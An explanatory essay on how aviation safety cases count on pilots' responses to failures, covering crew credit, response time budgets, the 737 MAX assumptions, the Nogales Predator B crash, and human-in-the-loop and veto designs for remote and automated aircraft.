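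Smaller aircraft have looser targets. For the simplest light aeroplanes, US guidance accepts a catastrophic failure condition once per million flight hours. Software for smaller aircraft can also be developed less rigorously. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, a catastrophic failure condition calls for development assurance level A, the strictest, on a large passenger aircraft, but may call for only level C on many light aircraft. A human response too unreliable for an airliner's safety case could therefore be sufficient for a small aircraft's.

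### What the rules ask about the crew

Two US rules and two industry standards cover most of this process for large aeroplanes. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 paper led by NASA researchers, review how they treat the crew:

- 14 CFR 25.1309, the rule on equipment failures, requires designers to limit how often failures could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and to alert the crew so that they can take corrective action.
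- 14 CFR 25.1302, the rule on equipment that the crew uses, requires its behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous". The crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task and, as far as practicable, to manage their own foreseeable errors.
- ARP4754B, a guideline from the standards organisation SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers use it to turn the results of the safety assessment into requirements, and to check the assumptions behind them.
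- ARP4761A, its companion, covers the safety assessment itself. For each failure condition, analysts must describe the response they expect from the crew and the effect of the failure on the crew.

The FAA added 25.1302 in a 2013 final rule. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* explains that the equivalent European rule was introduced because manufacturers had little or no guidance on how to address the crew's limitations and errors. It also acknowledges that compliance with rules about human abilities is open to much interpretation.

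Engineers make the assumptions about the crew early. Under ARP4761A, they first identify and classify the failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment. They then check whether the proposed design can meet the resulting targets, and later whether the finished design does. An error in the first step affects everything after it. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues find that this step is difficult for new kinds of aviation with varying levels of autonomy, and propose software tools to support it.

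### How crew credit changes the severity class

Counting on the crew's response can lower the calculated probability of an accident. It can also change how the failure condition is classified, and therefore the safety target it must meet. EASA, quoted by FlightGlobal, says that whether the crew's actions have the expected effect "directly affects the classification".

Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft's nose down, and the aircraft will crash unless the pilot corrects it within ten seconds. If engineers assume the pilot will do so, the remaining effect is a significant increase in workload, so they classify the condition as major. This raises its permitted rate from once per billion flight hours to once per 100,000.

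Classifying a fault as less severe because a pilot is expected to correct it assumes an extremely reliable pilot. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and causes a crash when uncorrected, pilots can fail to correct it no more than once in 10,000 times if the crash rate is to stay within one per billion hours. The classification does not state this pilot failure rate, so the engineers may never have to defend it. It is therefore useful to assess how severe each failure condition would be if the human did nothing.

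### The time budget

A correct response is useful only if it takes effect in time:

alert + noticing and orienting + deciding + command and link delay + aircraft response < time available

Response time is counted from the moment the failure occurs. The system first has to detect the failure and issue an alert. The human then has to notice the alert, work out what the aircraft is doing and choose a response. A remote pilot's command also has to travel over the radio link, and the aircraft then needs time to turn, slow down or level off.

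As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an uncrewed aircraft loses thrust at a height of 300 metres and descends at 10 metres per second. It reaches the ground in 30 seconds. A remote pilot might need:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Alert | 2 to 3 |
| Noticing and orienting | 10 to 12 |
| Deciding | 8 to 12 |
| Command and link delay | 2 to 3 |
| Aircraft response | 5 to 7 |
| Total | 27 to 37 |

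The fastest response leaves only three seconds, or 30 metres of height. If every total between 27 and 37 seconds were equally likely, the pilot would respond in time in only three cases out of ten. A better display might save a few seconds, but it would not shorten the aircraft's response. If the automation starts the response by itself, only the first and last steps remain, and they take 7 to 10 seconds. Tekaslan and Atkins give their landing planner at most three seconds to compute a path. Adding those three seconds would still leave the automation at least 17 seconds to spare.

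At 900 metres, the same descent takes 90 seconds, and a human response is much more plausible. A safety case could therefore count on the crew to respond to lost thrust in cruise, but not shortly after take-off. The designer would have to provide an automatic response at low altitude.

The Hudson River landing of US Airways Flight 1549 shows how much a delay in deciding can matter. Birds had disabled both engines shortly after take-off from New York's LaGuardia Airport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. According to the Board's accident report, pilots turned towards an airport immediately in 15 runs and landed there in 8 of them. In another run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia, to allow for the time a real crew would need, and did not reach the airport.

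The simulator pilots knew about the emergency in advance and had been briefed on the manoeuvre. The Board concluded that their immediate turns left out the time a real crew needs to recognise a bird strike and decide what to do. A single delayed run cannot establish how much delay was too much, but the result fits the later model, in which a runway remained reachable for up to 28 seconds. Almost half of the immediate turns also failed, so a faster decision would not have guaranteed reaching a runway, and the Board supported the captain's decision to land on the river.

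A manufacturer that times pilots who know what is coming measures mainly how fast they can fly the manoeuvre. The result leaves out noticing, orienting and deciding, which take up more than half of the time allowed in the illustration. *Predicting and mitigating crew error on the flight deck* suggests that better displays could help with these steps, and describes them as an underused protection against bird strikes compared with the certification of airframes and engines.

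### The human must succeed when the automation has failed

If a human acts as a backup for the automation, an accident requires a fault, a failure of the automation to handle it, and a failure of the human to step in. The accident rate is:

fault rate × P(automation fails, given the fault) × P(human fails, given the fault and the automation's failure)

Suppose that a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours (1e-5), and that the automation fails to handle it once in 1,000 cases (1e-3). The aircraft would then crash once in 100 million hours without a human, which is ten times the target for catastrophic conditions. The effect of adding a human depends on the last factor:

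| Human backup, after the automation has failed | Accident rate per flight hour | Target of 1e-9 |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 1e-8 | Missed |
| Fails 3 times in 10 | 3e-9 | Missed |
| Fails once in 10 | 1e-9 | Just met |
| Fails once in 100 | 1e-10 | Met, with a factor of 10 to spare |

In this calculation, the human only matters when the automation has already failed, and those cases are likely to be harder than ordinary training or a test in which the fault appears by itself. The automation may have failed without an alert, or hidden the fault for several minutes by compensating for it. A human who has only watched until then may also have lost track of what the aircraft is doing. Training or a test of a single fault might well produce a failure rate of one in 100, but if the human fails three times in ten under these harder conditions, the design misses its target by a factor of three.

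Pilots' average failure rate would barely show that they respond worse when the automation fails and leaves them uninformed. Suppose pilots face 1,000 faults in a test, and the automation fails in this way during one of them. If they fail at a rate of 1% in the other 999 and 30% in that one, their average failure rate is 1.03%, compared with 1.00% if that case were as easy as the rest. Accidents in which both the automation and the pilot fail would be thirty times as frequent.

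Shared causes are the extreme version of this problem. If an electrical fault disables both the automation and the radio link, the remote pilot cannot help, because no command can reach the aircraft. Suppose a fifth of the automation's failures also cut the link. The human response then fails at least a fifth of the time, and the accident rate is at least 2e-9, even with a perfect remote pilot. The designer would have to separate the power supplies or add an onboard backup that does not depend on either.

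Designers may be able to reduce this dependence by having the automation detect its own failure early and report it clearly, so that the human does nearly as well as in the easier test. In the example above, reducing human failures from three in ten to one in ten would just meet the target, and would have the same effect as making the automation three times as reliable.

The more reliable pilots need to be for a safety case to hold, the harder that reliability is to show by testing. To show with 95% confidence that pilots fail no more than once in 10 times, a manufacturer needs 29 independent test runs with no pilot failures. It needs 299 runs to show once in 100, and about 30,000 to show the once in 10,000 implied by the earlier example of a nose-down fault. Each run also needs a pilot who does not expect the fault, which rules out anyone who has already seen it in a test. Testing can therefore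 support a safety case that needs a human to succeed nine times out of ten, but one that needs near-perfection has to rest on judgement or on evidence from years of service.

### The assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each accident, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This function moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

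According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, counter it with the normal controls, and trim away the remaining force on the control column. If necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure that included cutting electrical power to the stabiliser's trim motor. On this basis, Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as a major hazard.

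Boeing had checked the classification in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this movement. In the accidents, the same failure also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with indications of unreliable airspeed and altitude. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB found that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload, and that this combination did not prompt the accident crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

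The safety case needed evidence of how pilots respond when a failed sensor causes the stabiliser to move and also affects everything else that depends on it. The simulator tests examined only their response to the stabiliser moving. The expected response was possible, since a Lion Air crew who had the same problem on the flight before the first accident cut power to the trim motor and landed safely. But a classification that depends on crew credit needs a response that pilots can reliably be expected to make.

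The NTSB also criticised the certification process because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to consider multiple alerts and indications. The Board issued seven recommendations to the FAA and called for more robust tools and methods to validate those assumptions. Its concern therefore applies to any aircraft whose assessment relies on a prompt crew response, including aircraft with no equivalent of MCAS.

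### Awareness, time and skill

According to Neogi and colleagues, a pilot is a credible safeguard against a failure only with enough awareness of the situation to respond, enough time, and the skill to carry out the response. If any of these is missing, it may not be possible to rely on the pilot in the safety assessment.

The conditions interact. A pilot who already knows that a battery is weak needs less time to respond when it fails. A pilot who rarely flies by hand may take longer to choose a manoeuvre and fly it less well, which uses up height. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had several minutes after their autopilot disconnected, but did not regain an accurate understanding of what the aircraft was doing. A safety case should therefore include a test of the three conditions together in a realistic emergency.

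A NASA-funded simulation by Pennsylvania State University, which Neogi and colleagues summarise, shows how hard it is to maintain awareness. It modelled a day of drone deliveries in which five electric vehicles made 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy unless somebody noticed. The researchers varied how the simulated team members monitored each other's work, and no form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. The results depended on who had which information and when they checked it. When workload rose, monitoring often came too late to help. Because the team members were computer models, the simulation does not give human error rates, but it does show that assigning someone to monitor an aircraft is not enough to justify crew credit.

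The pilot also needs controls that can solve the problem. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an eight-rotor air taxi whose inner flight control system fails. This system continuously adjusts the rotors to keep the aircraft stable, and it is unclear what a pilot could do without it. A safety case cannot claim crew credit for such a failure, however alert and well trained the pilot is.

There is a good argument against judging humans only by the credit a designer can prove. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A functional hazard assessment lists the failures engineers have foreseen, so it cannot include credit for responding to unforeseen ones. If a designer removes the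 pilot because the safety calculation works without one, the aircraft also loses the pilot's ability to respond to failures no one foresaw.

This argument supports keeping a capable human available where possible, but it does not justify counting on that human to handle a particular failure. A pilot may be valuable in a slowly developing emergency that nobody predicted but unable to respond to lost thrust at 300 metres. The design therefore needs an automatic response to lost thrust, and it can also keep the pilot for emergencies nobody predicted.

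### Validating assumptions about crews

After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two SAE committees, S-18 (development assurance) and G-10 (human factors), to address human behaviour in safety assessments. According to Neogi and colleagues, manufacturers already have internal procedures for analysing crew responses, but the industry has no well-established document on how to validate them or what evidence is sufficient. An SAE subcommittee, S-18H, has begun drafting reports on how safety engineers and human factors specialists should work together.

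The first subject is the functional hazard assessment, where the crew's expected response affects the severity class. SAE and EUROCAE are developing the report, AIR7127, *Human Considerations for Functional Hazard Assessments*, which EUROCAE will publish as ER-041. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 lists it as still in development, and EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, the web page of S-18H's European counterpart, shows a draft with a target publication date of 30 June 2026. In June 2026, SAE did publish a related report, *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, which contains recommendations, not regulatory requirements. If AIR7127 has the same status, regulators would still have to decide how much of it to require.

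EASA has proposed a more direct approach in a draft certification memorandum, which says that most applicants do no systematic and structured work to show that their assumptions are valid. FlightGlobal reports that the memorandum would expect applicants, at a minimum, to have a documented process that produces traceable evidence, with emphasis on failures whose severity class depends on the crew. It would also require analysts to consider how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure, and whether their mistakes could create additional hazards. For the nose-down fault above, the analysts would have to justify the ten-second response before classifying the condition as major.

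A 2023 report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents. Its main topics include assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives a method for identifying likely errors, rating their severity and validating the results. Its *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) covers who should take part in the tests. This choice can decide the result, because an experienced test pilot may recognise a failure faster than the pilots who will fly the aircraft in service.

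Alert design needs similar work. In 2024, a human factors subcommittee that advises the FAA called for urgent research into how alerting systems can best direct a crew's attention and guide its response to failures. The subcommittee expected the research to take several years.

Once an aircraft is in service, operators can compare its crews' behaviour with the assumptions. EASA has issued guidance to manufacturers of large aeroplanes on analysing reports of events that involve human interventions, and has reminded airlines of their duty to report such events to manufacturers as well. This evidence comes too late for the first safety case. Neogi and colleagues expect new divisions of work between humans and machines to increase the number of assumptions that manufacturers cannot justify from experience, and conclude that these assumptions will need dedicated studies. A study of remote pilots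 would have to include the actual control station, realistic link delays, and failures the pilots do not expect.

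## The human in the loop, where the pilot decides and acts

On an airliner, a pilot still decides how to respond to most contingencies and then carries out the response. Minor contingencies are common. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on a programme in which trained observers audited 9,155 normal airline flights. The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of the flights, and only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally programmed it. Most malfunctions do not lead to an accident or incident, largely because pilots deal with them.

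### With a pilot aboard

Suppose the oil pressure in one engine of a twin-engine airliner drops during cruise. A crew of two would typically go through six steps:

1. Alert: a tone sounds and a message appears. One pilot looks after the flight path while the other deals with the fault.
2. Diagnosis: the engine may be losing oil, or a sensor may have failed. The pilots compare the pressure with the oil temperature and quantity, and notice whether the engine sounds or feels different.
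3. Checklist: if the other readings confirm the problem, they follow the written procedure, which may tell them to reduce thrust and then shut down the engine. Both pilots check that they have the correct lever before either of them moves it.
4. Choice: they compare the airports within reach by distance, weather, runway length and emergency services.
5. Coordination: they declare an emergency to air traffic control and ask for a lower altitude and a direct route, so that the controller can move other aircraft out of the way.
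6. Execution: they fly the descent and landing, watch the remaining engine, and change the plan if something else goes wrong.

The steps often overlap. A crew may turn towards an airport before finishing the checklist, and in an urgent case it turns before informing the controller.

Diagnosis is often the hardest step, because a checklist helps only if the crew has picked the right one. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warns that a failed airspeed or angle-of-attack sensor can cause a cascade of unexpected indications. Several failures at once may call for several checklists. Pilots cannot train for every combination, but the group recommends practising a general response to sensor failures based on the aircraft's attitude and engine power. A pilot who no longer trusts the airspeed reading can set a nose angle and a power level known to keep the aircraft flying safely, and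 then look for the cause.

### From a control station

A remote pilot goes through the same steps with less information. In the airliner, the crew might feel the failing engine vibrate, hear its pitch change or smell hot oil. A remote pilot receives only what the sensors measure and the link transmits. If the aircraft has no vibration sensor, the pilot has one less way to tell an oil leak from a faulty pressure reading. A camera in the nose gives a narrower view than cockpit windows and may miss smoke behind the aircraft or a storm to one side.

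The link between the pilot and the aircraft adds delay. Over a direct radio link of 200 kilometres, a signal takes less than a thousandth of a second. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a command sent through one takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft, and the picture showing the result takes at least as long to return. The pilot therefore sees the effect of a command after about half a second at the earliest, and processing adds to this. At 120 knots, the aircraft covers about 30 metres in half a second.

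A half-second delay hardly matters when a remote pilot sends a new destination, but in a gusty landing flown by hand, the pilot is correcting a position that the aircraft has already left and can easily overcorrect. It is therefore safer for the pilot to command a heading or altitude and let the autopilot move the control surfaces.

Coordination with controllers may also depend on the link. If the aircraft relays the pilot's voice radio, losing the link cuts off radio contact with controllers too, and the pilot has to telephone them.

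A control station has some advantages too. Smoke or a loss of cabin pressure in the aircraft does not affect the pilot, who can also call in an engineer or hand over to a rested colleague.

### Emergencies without a checklist

The main safety argument for leaving decisions to a pilot is that people can handle situations no designer foresaw. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group gives several examples. In 2005, a software flaw on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 let the flight computer and autopilot use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documentation had no specific instructions for the upset that followed. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on approach to London Heathrow, which was unprecedented. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, but the crew kept it under control with its wings level.

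Neogi and colleagues, who make this argument, acknowledge that there is little data on how people succeed, since most research concentrates on their errors.

They cite a malfunction in 55% of the rescued incidents and no checklist for over 45% of those malfunctions. Both figures come from the 2013 report, whose sample contained only 20 major incidents. These were officially investigated events that did not count as accidents. Each involved a transport aircraft with two pilots and a problem in managing the flight path or the aircraft's energy (its speed and height). Each incident occurred, or its report appeared, after a 1996 FAA study, and the final report was available by July 2009.

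In a sample of 20, 55% is 11 incidents. If the 45% is a share of those 11, as Neogi and colleagues present it, it represents five incidents. However, the original report generally gives its categories as shares of all the incidents in a set, and 45% of 20 would be nine. Either way, the number of cases is very small.

The same report allows a comparison with accidents and normal flights:

| Set of flights | Number | Share with a malfunction as a threat or factor |
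|---|---|---|
| Normal flights with an observer | 9,155 | 20% |
| Major incidents | 20 | Over 50% |
| Accidents | 26 | 15% |

The 11 incidents and four or so accidents are not enough to calculate how often pilots rescue a flight after a serious malfunction, because investigators choose which incidents to examine. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group notes that investigators opened many of these cases because a failure was unexpected. This probably makes malfunctions without a checklist look more common than they are. A success rate would require a count of all serious malfunctions, including those that crews handled without an investigation and those that ended in an accident. The group also warns that its percentages do not represent frequencies in actual operations.

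In more than half of the incidents, the pilots were "out of the loop", meaning they were not following the aircraft closely enough to be ready to take control. In about 45%, automation did not work well under unusual conditions. The study is good evidence that unforeseen failures happen and that crews can survive them. It does not show how often this happens, or whether a remote pilot with fewer cues would do as well as two pilots aboard.

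### Decision aids that give reasons

Software can do much of the time-consuming work of comparing airports while leaving the choice to a person. HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), a NASA presentation, describes a system for ground staff who support airliners flying with a reduced crew. The system recommends an airport when bad weather, a system failure or a medical emergency affects a flight. A table gives the reasons for the recommendation, and sliders show the weight of each factor. The operator can change the weights or ask for the ratings of other airports.

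A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the reasons are useful. A passenger falls ill, and the system rates two airports from 0 to 10:

| Factor | Initial weight | Changed weight | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 50% | 30% | 9 | 6 |
| Weather and runway | 40% | 40% | 8 | 8 |
| Medical care nearby | 10% | 30% | 3 | 9 |
| Total with initial weights | | | 8.0 | 7.1 |
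| Total with changed weights | | | 6.8 | 7.7 |

The system first recommends Airport A, mainly because it is closer. A doctor on board then reports that the passenger needs a specialist hospital. The operator sees that medical care has a weight of only 10% and raises it, and Airport B then ranks higher. If the screen had shown only "Airport A", the operator would have had to guess whether the system had taken the hospital into account.

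People who tried the NASA system liked these features. They rated having the table 8.33 out of 9 and its help with diversion decisions 7.67. They rated the weights 8.33 on both questions, and 7.83 for improving the automation's ability to handle unusual situations. One participant said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision without knowing the reason for it.

These ratings measure participants' opinions, not whether they chose better airports or chose them faster, and the averages may come from as few as six people. Transparency may also make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation if the explanation sounds plausible. A useful experiment would give the reasons to only some participants, include some bad recommendations, and measure how often each group rejects them.

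Hidden assumptions are a known danger of such aids. Before a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the runway at Chicago Midway in 2005, its pilots had calculated the landing distance on an onboard laptop without fully knowing the assumptions behind the result. The NTSB later recommended that such devices display their critical assumptions automatically and clearly. For a diversion aid, these might include the age of the weather report or the assumed glide performance after an engine failure.

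The HAT Lab system also has settings that determine who makes the decision. The operator chooses from several options in "Select" and performs the task in "Manual", so both settings keep a human in the loop. "Veto" and "Auto" let the system act without waiting for the operator to decide. The same recommendations can therefore be used with different levels of human involvement.

### The Predator B accident near Nogales

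On 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B of US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, during a night flight along the border. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the aircraft's ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second.

One lever had a different function on each console. On the flying console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the iris. The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. Before transferring control to the camera console, the pilot therefore had to move its levers to match those on the flying console.

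Shortly after the pilot took over at 03:00, a screen on the first console went blank and then returned with frozen data. He decided to switch consoles, but was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. The recorded data show what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the position that closes the fuel valve |
| 03:33:01 | The engine-out warning appears |
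| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the aircraft |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height, but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that the second console's main display did not show engine data because the camera operator did not need it. Another display showed the engine warning among several others, without ranking them by urgency. The station also used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard it but thought it signalled the loss of the satellite link.

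The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too. It was working, and the investigators concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead, he decided to cut the link so that the aircraft would begin its automatic lost-link procedure, and the technician switched off the ground transmitter. The procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without an engine. The aircraft glided below the ground station's line of sight, and the crew could not regain contact.

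Losing the engine also disabled other protections. The aircraft ran on its battery and, to save power, switched off its backup satellite link and its transponder, which reports its identity and altitude to controllers. The automatic ignition system could not work without the satellite link. Controllers expected the aircraft to follow its usual lost-link route at 15,000 feet, but it was descending through airspace that other aircraft could use. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency. The aircraft crashed at about 03:50 within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

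The pilot's response to the frozen console turned a fairly mild contingency into an emergency. When the console froze, the engine was running and the autopilot was holding altitude, airspeed and heading, so he probably had time for the checklist.

The NTSB found that the probable cause included the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor whom the agency had required to be in the station. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B. Most of his experience with uncrewed aircraft was on the Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, and his training records listed no specific training in switching consoles. The log also contained 16 earlier lockups since December 2005. The Board named the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance and the agency's inadequate oversight as contributing factors.

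The design made a forgotten step dangerous, as an earlier incident had shown. In July 2004, a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard lost engine power in the same way after a change of operating position, but its crew restarted the engine. After the Nogales accident, the agency and the manufacturer considered a change that would block a transfer of control while the lever positions did not match. This would be a better safeguard than another checklist reminder because it would also protect a pilot who forgets or is in a hurry. The NTSB also asked for clear warnings, ranked by urgency, and a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link.

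### How this level can fail

With a human in the loop, a contingency can go wrong in several ways:

- Wrong diagnosis: the pilot carries out a correct procedure for the wrong problem. Airlines told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that shallow knowledge of the aircraft's systems and too much reliance on automated checklists could make this more likely when failures are partial or combined.
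- Overload: the pilot has too much to read, compare and do. Information overload was much more frequent in the group's major incidents than in its accidents or pilots' own reports.
- Slow response: the pilot makes the right decision, but too late. As the earlier time budget and Flight 1549 show, a few seconds can be decisive at low altitude.
- Mistakes caused by the interface: the pilot intends the right action, but the system does something else. One airline described a flight computer that accepted a particular altitude restriction and displayed it plausibly, but then gave the wrong guidance.
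- No response: the link fails, the console freezes, or the pilot becomes incapacitated.

A second person can help with most of these problems. When the instructor entered the station at Nogales, he saw that the controls were in the wrong position, but the link was already off. However, a second person only helps if they check independently. Failures to cross-check another pilot's inputs or actions appeared in almost 60% of the accidents in the 2013 report, more than twice the share in normal flights.

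When a remote pilot doesn't respond, the safeguard needed depends on the cause. If the link fails, the aircraft can detect the missing signal and begin its lost-link procedure. If a lone pilot collapses while the link is working, the signal continues and that procedure never starts. The control station would need its own way to detect an absent or incapacitated pilot, such as a regular prompt to press a button, and would have to alert a colleague or trigger an automatic response when no one answers.

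## The human on the loop, where the automation acts and the pilot can stop it

With a human on the loop, the automation may start its response immediately, or announce it and start after a short countdown. The pilot can veto the response, change part of it (e.g. choose a different runway), or replace it by taking control. On some Airbus airliners, for example, the autopilot can fly a TCAS advisory while the pilots monitor it and disconnect it if necessary.

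When a remote pilot vetoes an automated response, the problem that triggered it remains. For example, if the pilot cancels a diversion prompted by a battery fault, the aircraft still has the fault. The control station should therefore show both what the aircraft is about to do and what it will do if the pilot vetoes that action.

### Asking for consent or allowing a veto

A veto design carries out a response unless the pilot objects, whereas a consent design keeps the human in the loop by proposing a response and waiting for the pilot to approve it. The two are adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human.

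Consent and veto designs give the same result when the pilot answers promptly and correctly. If the pilot doesn't answer, the automation acts only in the veto design. Suppose the automation chooses the right response in 95% of contingencies, and the pilot fails to answer in 10%. A consent design would then miss a needed response in 9.5% of contingencies, while a veto design would carry out a wrong response in 0.5%. Consent would be safer only if a wrong response did more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one.

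When most alarms are false, as they usually are for rare faults, the automation will carry out many unnecessary responses for each necessary one if the pilot does not intervene. That gives designers good reason to require the pilot's consent before a drastic response such as ditching, instead of relying on the pilot to stop it.

The lack of a veto is also ambiguous, because the records look the same whether the pilot agreed with the response, had not finished reading the message, or was asleep. An operator therefore cannot use a low number of vetoes as evidence that the automation is choosing well. A consent system at least records that someone pressed a button, although not how carefully they thought about it.

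### How long to wait for an objection

A longer veto window gives the pilot more time to catch a wrong response, but it also delays the right ones. Suppose that a drone has to make 1,000 emergency landings. The automation picks a suitable field in 900 cases and an unsuitable one in 100. With invented but plausible figures, the results might be:

| Veto window | Landings in an unsuitable field | Suitable landings that start too late | Total failures |
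|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 seconds | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| 20 seconds | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 40 seconds | 20 | 90 | 110 |

The 20-second window works best here, and the 40-second window is worse than having no window. A 10-second window achieves almost nothing because few pilots can notice the alert, orient and decide that quickly. Those steps took 18 to 24 seconds in the earlier time budget for a remote pilot.

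These figures would change with altitude, so a fixed window is a poor choice for a whole flight. The automation could instead calculate how long it can wait before the response would no longer work, and show the pilot that time.

The automation can avoid much of the delay of waiting for the pilot by starting with a reversible step. If the drone begins its descent while the pilot examines the camera picture, the pilot can stop the landing until the drone reaches the lowest height from which it can still climb away and reach another site. A parachute deployment can't be reversed, so the pilot has to object before it happens.

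How information is presented also affects how much time the pilot needs. In *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans*, Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues describe early NASA tests of a traffic management system for drones. Missing details made it harder for crews to understand the situation, but in more complex environments crews received too many messages to read. They also had to interpret unfamiliar terms and convert between units, and they needed more time for complex contingency decisions. The time allowed for a pilot to intervene may be long enough in a test with one clear fault but too short when several messages arrive together.

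### Are there really two checks?

The safety argument for this level is that each response passes two checks, because the automation selects it and the pilot then has a chance to reject it. If the automation is wrong in 10 of 1,000 responses and the pilot stops nine of those, one wrong response remains. This calculation assumes that the pilot's errors are independent of the automation's and that the pilot never stops a correct response.

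The pilot's errors are not independent of the automation's if the pilot's display shows only what the automation's sensors report. This can be seen in two crashes of Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone that lands automatically. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* explains that one pitched into the ground in Wales in October 2014 because its system registered a landing while it was still on final approach. According to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*, the system issued no alerts, and the crew thought everything was perfect for landing. The defence publication Janes reports that another Watchkeeper stalled in February 2017 after ice in its airspeed probe disrupted its flight-control systems. If a pilot's only airspeed reading comes from an iced probe, the pilot has no other reading to check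 it against.

Suppose that four of the ten wrong responses come from bad data that also appears on the pilot's screen. Even a perfect pilot could then stop only the other six. A pilot who catches nine-tenths of those six would leave between four and five wrong responses, instead of the one left by catching nine-tenths of all ten.

The remedies Prinzel and colleagues list include displays that show the user the same data the automation uses. These displays help a pilot find a mistake in the automation's reasoning, such as a diversion to an airport whose runway is too short. If the data are wrong, the pilot needs a separate source to detect the error, such as a camera, a ground radar, a different type of sensor, or an observer beside the runway.

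The other assumption may matter even more. If the automation is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and the pilot wrongly stops 1% of those, that adds about ten failures. With the one wrong response the pilot misses, the total is about 11, slightly more than the ten failures without a pilot. As the automation improves, the pilot has fewer bad responses to catch and more good ones to interrupt.

Vetoing a correct response and failing to veto a faulty one need not be equally harmful. A pilot who wrongly cancels a diversion may have ten minutes to change their mind, while a wrongly deployed parachute ends the flight. But a trial of a veto design has to measure both errors, because a pilot who vetoes everything will get a perfect score if the trial includes only faulty responses.

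### What happens to people who only watch

Research on the limits of monitoring began with wartime radar operators, who missed signals on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate rose only slightly during the rest of the two-hour test. Much of the decline therefore happened in the first hour, well within the length of an ordinary flight.

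People also have less reason to check automation that usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers control a simulated aircraft's path and fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about 82% of these failures when the automation's reliability varied over time, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. Engineers normally want automation to perform steadily, but here steady performance led people to monitor the automation less well.

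People can also act on wrong advice when better evidence is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some students in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it. In a veto design, a pilot could similarly overlook a contingency that the automation has missed or let a bad response proceed.

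In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the loss of awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of a computer system, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. The loss was smaller when participants had shared in the decisions. The researchers concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

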